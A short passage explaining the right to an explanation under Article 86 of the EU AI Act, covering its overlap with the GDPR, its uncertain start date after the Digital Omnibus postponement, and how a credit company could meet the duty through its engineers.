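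Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, notes that AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR may take precedence in a case like the Austrian one.

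The date from which the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies is not entirely clear. The Act's general date was 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems used in fields such as employment, education and essential services. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have kept the earlier date. But the postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk, and people probably can't use the right effectively until those rules apply.

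Article 86 does not mention causes, though it would be hard to state the main elements of a decision without saying what affected the decision. Both Article 86 and the GDPR place the duty to explain on an organisation, and neither requires the system to explain itself or to represent anything with symbols. A credit company could meet this duty by having its engineers test the network and write to the customer in plain language, even if the network could not produce a sentence.
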